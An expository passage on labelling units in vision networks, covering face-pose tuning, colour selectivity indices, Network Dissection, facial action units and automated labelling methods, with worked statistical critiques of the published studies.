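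A unit's weights can be interpreted by printing the weights from each important input unit as a separate small grid, next to that input unit's maximising image. In InceptionV1, this shows that one unit responds to cars by combining window patterns above with wheel patterns below. The interpretation depends on the input units being labelled correctly. If the "wheel" unit also responds to something else, the car label will contain the same mistake.

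Factorising works best for units built from the same few components. Voss and colleagues took six units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Two mixtures of input units, one for fine detail and one for smoothness, described most of the six units' incoming weights when arranged in different ways. In less tidy cases, a single mixture can combine unrelated features. The method also keeps only the main patterns, and Voss and colleagues don't know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on its many small weights.

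Another approach is to multiply the weights of successive layers to see how a unit depends on inputs two or more layers back. This requires ignoring or replacing each ReLU in between, which can hide the dependence completely. Suppose that p and q are the amounts of fine detail on the left and right of a boundary, and that a unit adds ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p). Its response is |p − q|, so it detects a difference in either direction. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, so the unit appears to ignore fine detail. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors. The same error can occur with complex Gabor units and texture detectors, because they too depend on rectification.

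## Controlled stimuli: how a filter responds as one property changes

A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one property of the image changes and everything else stays the same. The cosine formula for edge filters gives a tuning curve for orientation. No such formula exists for yaw, so researchers measure that curve, much as physiologists do with single brain cells.

To measure a yaw curve, a researcher photographs or renders the same head at a series of angles, runs the network on each image, reduces each activation map to one number and plots the numbers against the angle. They then repeat this with other people, because a curve from one person could depend on that person's hair or nose shape.

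The response curve can depend on which number is used to summarize each activation map. Suppose a unit's map contains a single 10 when the head faces left and four 5s when it faces right, with zeros everywhere else. The map's average is twice as high for the right-facing head, but its maximum is twice as high for the left-facing one. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values, is 10 for both. The same unit could therefore be labelled as responding more strongly to right-facing heads, to left-facing heads, or equally to both.

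### Yaw tuning in a network trained on identity

John, Dua and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Cost Transfer Learning of Face Tasks*, measured yaw tuning in VGG-Face, an older network trained on 2.6 million photographs to recognise people. They used the Head Pose Image Database, which has 2,790 photographs of 15 people at various tilts and at yaws from −90° to +90° in steps of 15°. For each photograph, they calculated the L2 norm of each of the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer.

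Some filters responded most to left-facing heads and some to right-facing ones. Others responded most to heads turned sideways in either direction, or to heads facing the camera. Nobody had trained the network to estimate pose, and recognising people ideally should not depend on pose.

John and colleagues plotted a few of the 512 filters, with a separate line for each of the 15 people, and did not count how many filters belong to each kind. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain the curves. If a filter's preference for left or right were random for each person, the chance that all 15 lines lean left would be 1 in 32,768, and the chance of finding at least one such filter among 512 would be about 1.6%. But all 15 people sat for the same database, so something in the room could also have made the lines agree.

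To find out how much information about pose the whole layer contains, John and colleagues averaged each of the 512 maps to one number and used linear regression to predict pose from these numbers. They used 20,000 celebrity photographs and nine pose classes that combine yaw and pitch. The prediction was correct for 85.2% of test photographs, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on pose.

These figures are hard to judge because the classes are 60° wide and John and colleagues don't report how common each one is. If most celebrities face the camera, a program that always answers "straight ahead" would also score well. John and colleagues then retrained VGG-Face for five other tasks, such as recognising gender or emotion, and predicted pose from each resulting network. All five scored slightly higher than the identity network, at 86.9% to 89.4%. They attribute the identity network's lower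 score to the need to recognise a person from any angle.

### How many filters does pose need?

John and colleagues also concluded that very few filters in each layer carry the information about another task such as pose. They based this on a form of regression called LASSO, which chooses the weights β to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\beta_0-x_i\cdot\beta\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

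where $y_i$ is the yaw in photograph i and $x_i$ is the list of average filter responses to it. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Raising λ leaves fewer filters in use. For each layer, they tried 100 values of λ and kept the smallest set of filters whose error was close to the lowest they had found. They then deleted the other filters from the network.

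For yaw, this made VGG-Face 96.5% smaller and reduced its computation by 65.5%. Most of the reduction in size comes from the dense layers, which the method also removes. In a network with VGG-Face's design, these layers hold about 130 million of the 145 million weights, so deleting them alone makes the network about 90% smaller. John and colleagues also give the layout of a pruned network for the nine pose classes. It keeps 409 of the 512 filters in the last layer and 3,231 of the original 4,224 overall. That is about three quarters of the filters, which is too many to call "very few".

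The pruned yaw network had a root-mean-square error of 38.97, presumably in degrees. If the test faces were spread evenly between −67.5° and +67.5°, a program that always answered 0° would have the same error. The real spread may be wider, and John and colleagues report that a network trained from scratch did worse. They also brought the pruned network close to the full network's accuracy by training it further. Still, an error of 39° is weak evidence that the remaining filters encode yaw precisely. The deleted filters may also be tuned to yaw, because LASSO may keep only one of two filters that carry the same information.

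### Units that don't prefer a view

Results from the top layers of other face networks look much less tidy. In *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues studied a network that summarises each face in 320 numbers, called features. They selected 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile photographs each. For each person and feature, they used a t-test to check whether the feature's average value differed between the two views.

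Whether a feature depended on the view varied from person to person. For one person, 55% of the features differed between frontal and profile views, but for George W. Bush only 2.5% did. The researchers had expected some features to depend on the view for everybody and others for nobody.

The number of photographs may account for part of this. With 20 photographs of each view, a difference must reach about 1.3 standard deviations to pass the strict significance threshold, compared with 0.4 for 200 photographs of each. A person with more photographs would therefore seem to have more view-dependent features, even if the network responded to everyone in the same way.

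In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured how much of each unit's variance in a larger network comes from identity and how much from viewpoint. They used about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people and the 512 units just below the output. On average, identity explained 69.1% of a unit's variance and viewpoint explained 0.2%. Viewpoint had a statistically significant effect on 54.7% of the units, but with so many photographs, an effect can be significant even if it explains only about 0.1% of the variance.

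All 512 units together predicted yaw to within 7.35°, while random sets of 32 did no better than chance. The yaw values used as ground truth were themselves estimates from a network, HyperFace. Parde and colleagues concluded that single units have no meaningful tuning to viewpoint, and that the information lies in weighted combinations of many units.

### Can both results be right?

Training doesn't explain the difference from VGG-Face, because all these networks learned to recognise people. The layer probably doesn't explain it for the 320-feature network either, because each feature pools one 7×7 map from the last convolutional layer, which is nearly where the VGG-Face responses come from. The larger network's 512 units may differ more from convolutional filters.

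The measures are a better explanation because neither study by Parde and colleagues could detect a unit that responds more to faces turned one way than the other. The 320-feature network mirrored every left-facing photograph before processing it. In the larger study, they grouped the photographs by the size of the yaw, ignoring its sign. Suppose a unit gives 3 at −60°, 5 at 0° and 7 at +60°. With equal numbers of left- and right-facing photographs, the two sides average 5, the same as the frontal view, so viewpoint seems not to affect the unit. The prediction to within 7.35° did use the sign, which suggests that the units carry left-right information that the unit-by-unit test could not detect.

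The choice of photographs also matters, because the curves for VGG-Face compare images of one person, whereas the percentages from Parde and colleagues compare images of thousands of people. The shares of 69.1% for identity and 0.2% for view mean that typical differences between people are about 19 times larger than those between views (√(69.1/0.2) ≈ 19). A unit could have a clear left-facing preference for every person and still respond more to one person's frontal face than to another's left-facing one. "Left-facing detector" would be a poor label for such a unit, even though its tuning curves would show a real preference.

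Running the Head Pose photographs through the larger network and plotting the responses of all 512 units against signed yaw, with a line for each person, would settle much of this.

### Mirror-image views

The VGG-Face filters that are most active for sideways heads respond similarly to left and right profiles. Neuroscientists have found cells with this mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in a face-processing area of the macaque brain. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco et al., 2024) investigates why networks also develop it.

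They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects, including 25 faces, from nine angles between −90° and +90°. All images were greyscale on a plain grey background, with equal average brightness and contrast. For each layer, they made a table D of the differences between the responses to every pair of views, where a difference is 1 minus the correlation. Their index is the correlation between this table and its mirror image:

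$$r(D, D^H), \qquad D^H_{j,k} = D_{j,\,n+1-k}$$

Here n is the number of views, and view n+1−k is the mirror image of view k. The index is high when a layer distinguishes between views but not between mirror-image views. For faces in AlexNet, the index stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first dense layer. In VGG-Face, it also peaked in the dense layers.

In the deeper convolutional layers, a mirrored picture tends to produce mirrored activation maps, a property called reflection equivariance. A unit that adds up a whole map discards the positions, so it gives the same response to both pictures. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced AlexNet's first dense layer with a plain average of each map, the level of mirror symmetry stayed nearly the same.

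The L2 norm also discards positions, which could explain how the VGG-Face study found sideways filters in a convolutional layer. For the same reason, a perfectly reflection-equivariant filter could not show a preference for left or right in that study. The filters that did show one must respond differently to a shape and its mirror image, as the worked-example filter does to the two kinds of vertical edge.

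A network can develop yaw tuning for faces without being trained on faces. Farzmahdi and colleagues found mirror-symmetric tuning for faces in a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, but very little in one trained on photographs of house numbers. The tuning appeared when they mirrored half of the digits but kept their labels, so that the network had to treat a 7 and a reversed 7 as the same digit. It disappeared again when they gave the reversed digits their own labels. A network trained to tell left-facing heads from right-facing ones must also distinguish mirror images, so its later layers probably respond to them differently.

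The simplest test of mirror symmetry in a single unit is to correlate its tuning curve with the same curve reversed. Responses of 9, 5, 1, 5, 9 from left to right profile give a correlation of 1, and responses of 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 give −1. Responses of 9, 5, 1, 3, 5 give 0.43, even though the left profile excites the unit almost twice as much as the right, so whether such a unit counts as mirror-symmetric depends on the cut-off. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that many lopsided units met an earlier study's criterion for mirror symmetry. Under a stricter criterion, the first dense layer of a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as the same layer of an untrained network.

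### Hair, ears and walls

When a head turns, the visible amounts of hair, ear and cheek also change. Yaw is therefore never the only property of the image that varies, even in a laboratory where only the head moves.

The filter from the worked example shows how misleading this can be. It responds to steps from dark to bright, and here it has a bias of −20. Its input is a row of pixels that crosses a head in profile, with hair of brightness 0, skin of 6 and a pale wall of 9. If the head faces the left of the picture, the row is wall, skin, hair, wall, or 9, 6, 0, 9, and the step of 9 from hair to wall gives a response of 27 − 20 = 7. If the head faces right, the row is 9, 0, 6, 9. The steps of 6 and 3 give sums of 18 and 9, both less than 20, so the response is zero.

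This unit detects strong vertical edges, but on a tuning curve it would look like a detector of left-facing heads, because dark hair meets the pale wall on the correct side only when the head faces left. If the wall is black, the largest step in either direction is 6, and the unit responds to neither head.

Changing the images in other ways can separate the possible explanations for a left-facing preference:

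| Change to the images | Unit responds to the turned face | Unit responds to hair against the wall | Unit responds to lighting from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror a left-facing photograph and compare it with a real right-facing one | Responses match | Responses match | Responses differ |
| Change the brightness of the wall | Preference remains | Preference changes | Preference remains |
| Cover the hair | Preference remains | Preference disappears | Preference remains |

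Mirroring alone would not show that the hair-and-wall unit responds to hair and wall rather than pose, because a mirrored left-facing photograph has the same arrangement of hair, skin and wall as a real right-facing one. It does test whether the lamps or the camera position caused the unit to respond more strongly to one direction.

A filter that responds most strongly to sideways heads may be detecting ears. An ear faces the camera in both profiles and is nearly edge-on from the front, so an ear detector would have the same response curve as a sideways-head detector. Covering the ear would distinguish between them, but the cover can add edges of its own, so the experiment also needs images with a patch of the same size elsewhere on the head.

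Farzmahdi and colleagues ran this test systematically on AlexNet's first dense layer. They covered random parts of each picture 5,000 times to find which pixels contributed most to a unit's response. The mirror-symmetric tuning remained when they kept only the most important quarter of the pixels and turned the rest grey, but disappeared when they removed that quarter instead.

Moving the remaining pieces to random places destroyed the overall shape of the head but largely preserved the tuning. These units therefore respond to local features that are visible from certain angles. A name such as "profile detector" is misleading because it suggests that the unit needs the outline of a head.

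The CMU photographs allow only a coarse plot of how Gravity Jack's network responds to yaw. A rendered head turned in steps of 5° would show the yaw angle at which the network's "left" output switches on.

### Rendered faces: shape and texture

With rendered faces, researchers can also change properties that no photographer can control. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, generated 26.25 million images of 2,000 artificial people, showing each person in every combination of three ages, seven expressions, 25 head directions and 25 directions of light. They trained a ten-layer network to recognise the people using 60% of the images, and it correctly identified the person in over 99.9% of the rest.

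To find out what the network relied on, Xu and colleagues randomly changed either the three-dimensional shape of a face or its texture (the colouring of the skin), making 10,000 variants of each kind for two of the people. The network recognised every variant with a changed shape, but its accuracy fell by about 55% when the texture changed. Human viewers, by contrast, see a slightly different person when the shape changes but not when the texture does. Even when the shape changes were five times larger than the person's own distinguishing features, which produced grotesque faces, the network still gave the original names 97% and 94% of the time.

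Xu and colleagues also examined the layer just below the output. Images with the same head direction produced similar activity there when they varied in shape, but not when they varied in texture. They concluded that viewpoint affects how this layer represents shape but not how it represents texture.

Another possible explanation is that the texture changes hid the effect of viewpoint, much as differences between people hide it in the percentages from Parde and colleagues. Both sets showed heads in the same five directions, but the texture changes affected the network far more than the shape changes did. To test this, one could reduce the texture changes until they affect the layer only as much as the shape changes do.

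In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues used the same kind of images to trace each property through the network. Head rotation about one axis had its clearest effect in the first four layers, ethnicity in the sixth and seventh, and identity in the tenth. Heads at the same angle line up almost pixel for pixel, so any early filter will respond to them similarly, and an early peak for rotation is therefore not evidence of pose detectors.

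Removing the finest of five bands of detail reduced the network's accuracy only to 97%, but removing the two finest reduced it to 16%. The network therefore needs some fine detail, such as the outlines of the eyebrows and nose, but these results don't show which filters supply it.

### Measuring colour selectivity

For colour, researchers have turned the idea of tuning into a single score. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, first collect up to 100 image patches that excite a unit most and average them, giving more weight to patches with stronger responses. They then find the direction v in which the colours of this average patch vary most, and compare it with the axis b that runs from black to white:

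$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90}\arccos\!\left(\frac{b\cdot v}{\|b\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

The angle is in degrees. If the average patch contains only greys, v lies along b and the index is 0. If it varies between red and green of equal brightness, the angle is 90° and the index is 1.

In VGG-M, an object-recognition network from 2014, about 40% of the units in the first layer were colour selective by this measure, 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers. Giving the network greyscale photographs raised its error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. VGG-M clearly relies on colour, but part of the increase could have occurred because the network was trained on colour photographs and grey ones were unfamiliar.

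The index measures selectivity for a particular colour. A unit that responds to any strong colour would have a low index, because its top patches would have many hues that average out to grey. The patches also come from ordinary photographs. Rafegas and colleagues found a unit that responds to red mushrooms, and its top patches alone can't show how much of the response depends on the red and how much on the mushroom.

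Removing the colour from those same patches can. In Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, the measurements of colour tuning come from both photographs and synthetic versions of them. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) gives a formula for a comparison of this kind:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w'_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the unit's response to patch j in colour and $w'_j$ is its response to the greyscale version. *Planckian Jitter* counts a unit as highly colour selective above 0.25 and as basically colour-blind below 0.1.

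The red-minus-green filter from the earlier table scores 1, because its response to any grey patch is zero. The red-only filter responds with 200 to both the red patch and the white patch. Removing the colour from the white patch changes nothing, so the index is 0. Removing it from the red patch, whose average brightness is 80, lowers the response to 80, so the index is 0.6. This filter's score therefore depends on whether its top patches are mostly red or mostly white.

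More recent work studies colour selectivity in networks without convolutional filters of this kind. *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks* (Bianco, 2025) considers DINOv2, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The greyscale comparison works on such networks without modification because it needs only a unit's responses, not its weights.

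## Measurements over large image sets: testing a label against every response

Controlled stimuli show how a unit responds to the changes a researcher thought of making. A large set of labelled photographs also contains things nobody thought of, so it is better for testing whether a unit responds almost exclusively to what its label describes.

To test a label, we can run the CMU photographs through a network and call a unit active on a picture if its strongest response there exceeds some threshold. Three numbers summarise the result. The unit's precision for the label is the share of the pictures on which it is active that fit the label. Its recall is the share of the pictures fitting the label on which it is active. The base rate is the share of all the pictures that fit the label.

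About 156 of the 624 CMU photographs show a left-facing head, a base rate of 25%. If a unit is active on 100 photographs and 60 of those show a left-facing head, its precision is 60% and its recall is 60/156, or 38%. The unit is active much more often on left-facing heads than on others, but it misses most of them. A precision of 60% would be weak evidence for the label "sunglasses", because half of all the photographs show sunglasses. Raising the activation threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

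### Network Dissection, step by step

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this kind of comparison pixel by pixel. They combined several labelled image sets into one collection, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels are masks that mark which pixels belong to the concept. Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

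For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and save the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps.
3. Stretch each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active. Each value goes at the centre of its receptive field, which avoids the shift towards the border described earlier.
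4. For every concept, count the pixels that are both active and inside the mask, and divide by the pixels that are active, inside the mask, or both.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest ratio, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The ratio in step 4 is the intersection over union, or IoU. If M(x) is the set of active pixels in image x and L(x) is the concept's mask, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

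The sums include every image with at least one label from the concept's category, so a few striking images can't determine the result.

Suppose a unit has 5,000 active pixels, a concept covers 40,000 pixels, and the two share 2,500. The union is 5,000 + 40,000 − 2,500 = 42,500, so the IoU is 2,500/42,500 = 0.059. The unit passes the cut-off and gets the label, even though half of its active area lies outside the concept and it misses 94% of the concept's pixels.

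IoU depends on precision p and recall r in a simple way:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

For the example, this is 2 + 16 − 1 = 17. A unit with perfect precision or perfect recall passes the cut-off even if the other measure is just over 4%. The single number doesn't distinguish these two cases, although they need quite different labels.

A cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance. If the 5,000 active pixels make up 0.5% of the collection, the collection has a million pixels and the concept's base rate is 4%. Active pixels scattered at random would share about 200 pixels with the concept, for an IoU of 0.0045. The unit in the example is therefore associated with the concept, though it would make a poor detector. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of labelled units but not which networks have more of them.

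### Colours, textures and objects by layer

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the kinds of unit in each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They used descriptions that people wrote and other people accepted, not the automatic labels.

| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Material or scene |
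|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 17 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 23 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 29 |

Colour and texture account for 55 of the 57 described units in the first layer and 35 of the 194 in the fifth. Objects account for 2 in the first layer and 114 in the fifth.

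None of the categories is for edges. By the definition given earlier, a first-layer unit can't detect texture, so many of the 19 "texture" units in the first layer are probably edge or stripe filters that had no category. People described one fourth-layer unit as responding to horizontal lines, but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". It labelled another unit "chequered" where people saw windows.

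The method could not label any filter in a face-pose network "edge detector". It could not use the label "left ear" either, because Bau and colleagues merged labels that differ only in words such as "left" and "top". Merging these labels discards the most useful distinction for a network whose task is to tell left from right.

Adding edge masks to the collection would help, but thin shapes tend to get low IoU scores. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, so each value in a map covers a square four pixels wide when the map is stretched to the size of the image. A line one pixel wide fills at most about a quarter of the squares it runs through, so even a perfect edge detector could score only about 0.25.

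Common colours cover too many pixels to score well on IoU. A unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels, so for a concept that covers a larger share q of them, the highest possible IoU is 0.005/q. The eleven colour names divide up every pixel in the collection, so the average colour covers about 9%, and a unit active only on that colour can reach at most 0.055. No unit can pass the cut-off for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels. This may be one reason why raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels for describable first-layer units, compared with 71% in the fifth layer. Another reason, according to Bau and colleagues, is that Broden's colour and texture concepts suit only a minority of first-layer units.

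They also found almost no colour units in a network trained to colour greyscale images. This agrees with the argument that a network for the greyscale CMU photographs can't detect hue, although one of its units might still get the colour label "black" by responding to darkness.

### Would any direction do?

With over a thousand concepts to choose from, almost any mixture of units might match one. An earlier study found no difference in interpretability between single high-level units and random combinations of units. If this were true in general, naming individual filters would have little point.

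Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in the fifth layer of the scene-recognition AlexNet, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. If f(x) is the layer's original output, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). The next layer can recover f(x) by computing Qᵀr, so the network gives the same answers. They then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures and counted how many different concepts matched at least one of them.

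The rotation reduced this count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated units. After they retrained the top layers, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

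Names fit mixtures of units less well because a mixture responds to everything its component units respond to. An equal mixture of a hair unit and an eye unit is active for both hair and eyes, so neither name describes it. The drop in fit shows that training aligned many of this layer's units with concepts people recognise, and that the network could have solved the task without this alignment.

In the same experiment, random mixtures still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the real units did, so a score above the cut-off doesn't show that a particular unit is special. Top images can't show this either. One rotated unit was a "head" detector whose strongest images looked highly consistent, although its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit.

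Further training can change what a unit responds to. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, 139 of the 256 fifth-layer units kept their concepts. Of the 117 that changed, including one that switched from white dogs to waterfalls, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. Labels that describe these visual properties may therefore survive retraining better than object names do. Still, anyone who retrains an object network to estimate face pose should measure its filters again instead of copying their published labels.

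### Matching filters to facial movements

Broden has few labels for what a face is doing, but psychologists have a detailed vocabulary for this, the Facial Action Coding System. It describes expressions as combinations of action units, such as raising the inner brows or pulling the corners of the lips. Two studies used it to label filters in networks that recognise emotions.

Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, trained a network with three convolutional layers on greyscale faces 96 pixels wide. By the receptive-field calculation given earlier, each third-layer value depends on a patch 32 pixels wide, a third of the picture's width, which is enough to cover a mouth or an eyebrow but not a whole face.

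They chose ten of the 256 third-layer filters and, for each facial action, compared the filter's maximum responses on images with and without the action. If Q(b) and R(b) are the shares of these two groups that fall into response range b, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,R) = \sum_b Q(b)\,\ln\frac{Q(b)}{R(b)}$$

Each filter was then labelled with the facial action that had the largest divergence. Three of the ten filters matched the "lip corner puller", which appears in smiles, and the others matched actions such as wrinkling the nose or stretching the mouth. In most cases, the action fitted the part of the face shown in the filter's visualisations. Khorrami and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

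KL divergence uses weak responses as well as strong ones, which is an advantage over looking at top images, but it doesn't show whether a filter responds more strongly or more weakly to faces with the label. If a filter responds strongly to 80% of smiles and 20% of other faces, the divergence over two response ranges, strong and weak, is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼ = 0.83. A filter that responds strongly to 20% of smiles and 80% of other faces has the same divergence, even though smiling tends to weaken its response.

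Rare actions can also score highly by chance. If an action appears in only three images, and an unrelated filter responds strongly to half of all images, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the filter's responses to all three fall in the same range. The divergence is then ln 2 = 0.69, nearly as high as for the smile filter. Khorrami and colleagues used the last three expressive frames of each video sequence, so three images of a rare action might all come from the same moment.

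Breuer and Kimmel (2017), in *Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions*, checked more filters, but only on the N images that activated each filter most. They accepted a match only if a single facial action appeared in all N images. 43 of 50 active filters passed, and they describe the correlation with the coding system as "amazingly high".

The result is hard to judge because N is described only as small and the frequency of each action isn't reported. Suppose five actions each appear, independently, in half of the images. The chance that at least one of them appears in all N random images is 49% for N = 3, 15% for N = 5 and less than 1% for N = 10. Neighbouring frames among the top images would raise these chances.

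Even if chance isn't the explanation, the filters may respond to something that accompanies the facial action. Khorrami and colleagues point out that people often show their teeth when they smile. A filter labelled "lip corner puller" could be responding to a bright patch with dark borders, more like an edge or brightness detector. Closed-lip smiles would distinguish these explanations, because the lip corners move while the teeth stay hidden.

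Either method would work for head pose, with "left", "right" and "up" in place of the facial actions. Each pose has a base rate of about a quarter in the CMU set, so the top five images for a filter unrelated to pose would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being left-facing heads. That calculation assumes the five images are independent, so five photographs of the same person would be much weaker evidence.

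### When the strongest responses mislead

The 60 photographs that excite a unit most can give a good idea of its precision at a very high threshold, but they show very little about its recall. For an example, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded the responses of AlexNet's units to the 721,536 photographs of objects and animals that the network classified correctly. One unit in the first dense layer looks like a monarch butterfly detector, because monarchs appear in 59 of its top 60 photographs. That is a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that an earlier study had used as its standard for an object detector.

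But the collection has 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the top 60 include fewer than 5% of them. The unit's response is exactly zero for 72 of the monarch photographs.

Lowering the threshold finds more monarchs but also lets in many other photographs. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the recall minus the false-alarm rate (the share of other photographs on which the unit is active). The highest value was 0.82, which would result from a recall of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, for example. Only 0.17% of the photographs show monarchs, so at those rates the unit would be active on about 1,170 monarchs and 86,000 other photographs, and its precision would be 1.3%. Gale and colleagues likewise found that about 99% of the photographs above the best threshold show something other than a monarch.

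Another common index compares the unit's average response to the class, $\mu_A$, with its average response to everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

This unit scores 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Its average for monarchs is 39.2, so its average for everything else must be about 1.6. That average is low mainly because the unit gives zero for more than four fifths of all the photographs. A reader can't tell from the average alone that the unit still responds to tens of thousands of photographs.

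IoU wouldn't exclude the label either. With the threshold set just below the top 60, the IoU over whole photographs is 59/(60 + 1,241 − 59) = 0.048, which would pass Network Dissection's cut-off. Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in larger networks. None reached 75% precision on their photographs, and at least one had no buses in its top 60.

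These results count against object names more than against colour or texture names. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. If one of these is an orange-and-black pattern, for example, "orange-and-black pattern detector" could be a good label. Testing that label would require photographs labelled for the pattern instead of for species.

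In the same study, Gale and colleagues made 100 maximising images for each of 3,299 units, using a generator that keeps the images realistic, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people judged each unit.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First dense layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
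| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

People reached 80% agreement on a name for only about 11 of the 256 convolutional units. For about a third of those units, the name matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most. It never matched the class with the highest index of averages. One unit's images looked like dogs to everyone, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its class by the index was "monitor".

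Volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The 4.3% therefore shows that few convolutional units produce images in which people recognise an object, though the other units may still be possible to name. The low figure matters little for a network whose filters are supposed to detect edges and textures.

### High recall with little selectivity

A test that measures only recall can be just as misleading. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) labelled the 64 units in a dense layer of a scene-recognition network. A program compared the objects in images that strongly activated a unit with those in images that barely activated it, and chose labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. The researchers then searched Google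 Images for each label and fed the results to the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images also activated it.

| Label | Active on images of the label | Active on other images | Precision if the base rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, dome | 90.4% | 78.2% | 11% |
| Mountain, bushes | 87.0% | 25.0% | 28% |

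The last column follows from the other two. If 100 of 1,000 images fit "building, dome", the unit would be active on 90 of them and on 704 of the other 900, and 90/794 is 11%. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether an image shows a domed building from seeing that the unit is active. The "mountain, bushes" unit has slightly lower recall but is much more informative.

"Building, dome" was the program's second choice for its unit. The first choice, "building", had much the same problem (89.0% and 72.3%) and failed the study's significance test on a smaller set of held-out images. "Building, dome" passed that test, but passing doesn't make the label useful, because even a small difference between the two groups becomes statistically significant with enough images.

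Dalal and colleagues say that a unit counts as active if its response is at least 80% of its maximum, but their numbers don't fit this. For one unit that threshold is 8.72, and they report that 91% of the crosswalk images exceed it, yet the median response to those images is 4.13. The percentages look more like the share of images with any response above zero. With a higher threshold, the "building, dome" unit might prove more selective.

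### Names written by other models

Network Dissection can return only concepts that someone has already marked in a collection of images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods that use language and image models to avoid this restriction. MILAN trains a captioning model on human-written descriptions of units so that it can describe new units in free text. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's top images with a large list of possible names, using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a piece of text. Describe-and-Dissect captions the parts of the images that most activate the unit, has a language model condense the captions into candidate names, and generates images of the candidates.

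All three begin with images that strongly activate the unit, so they can repeat the butterfly mistake. MAIA also gives an AI agent tools to choose, generate and edit photographs. The agent can test its proposed label, for example by removing the hair from a face and measuring the response again. This automates the controlled experiments in the previous section. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach to neurons in the monkey visual system, testing the proposed labels on computer models of those neurons.

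LINE starts with a list of object names and the unit's responses to images of them. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new name based on the list, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to the pictures becomes the name's score. The language model then proposes one broader name based on the best three, and the highest-scoring name becomes the unit's label. For one unit, the proposals went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the final broader name was "physical exercise".

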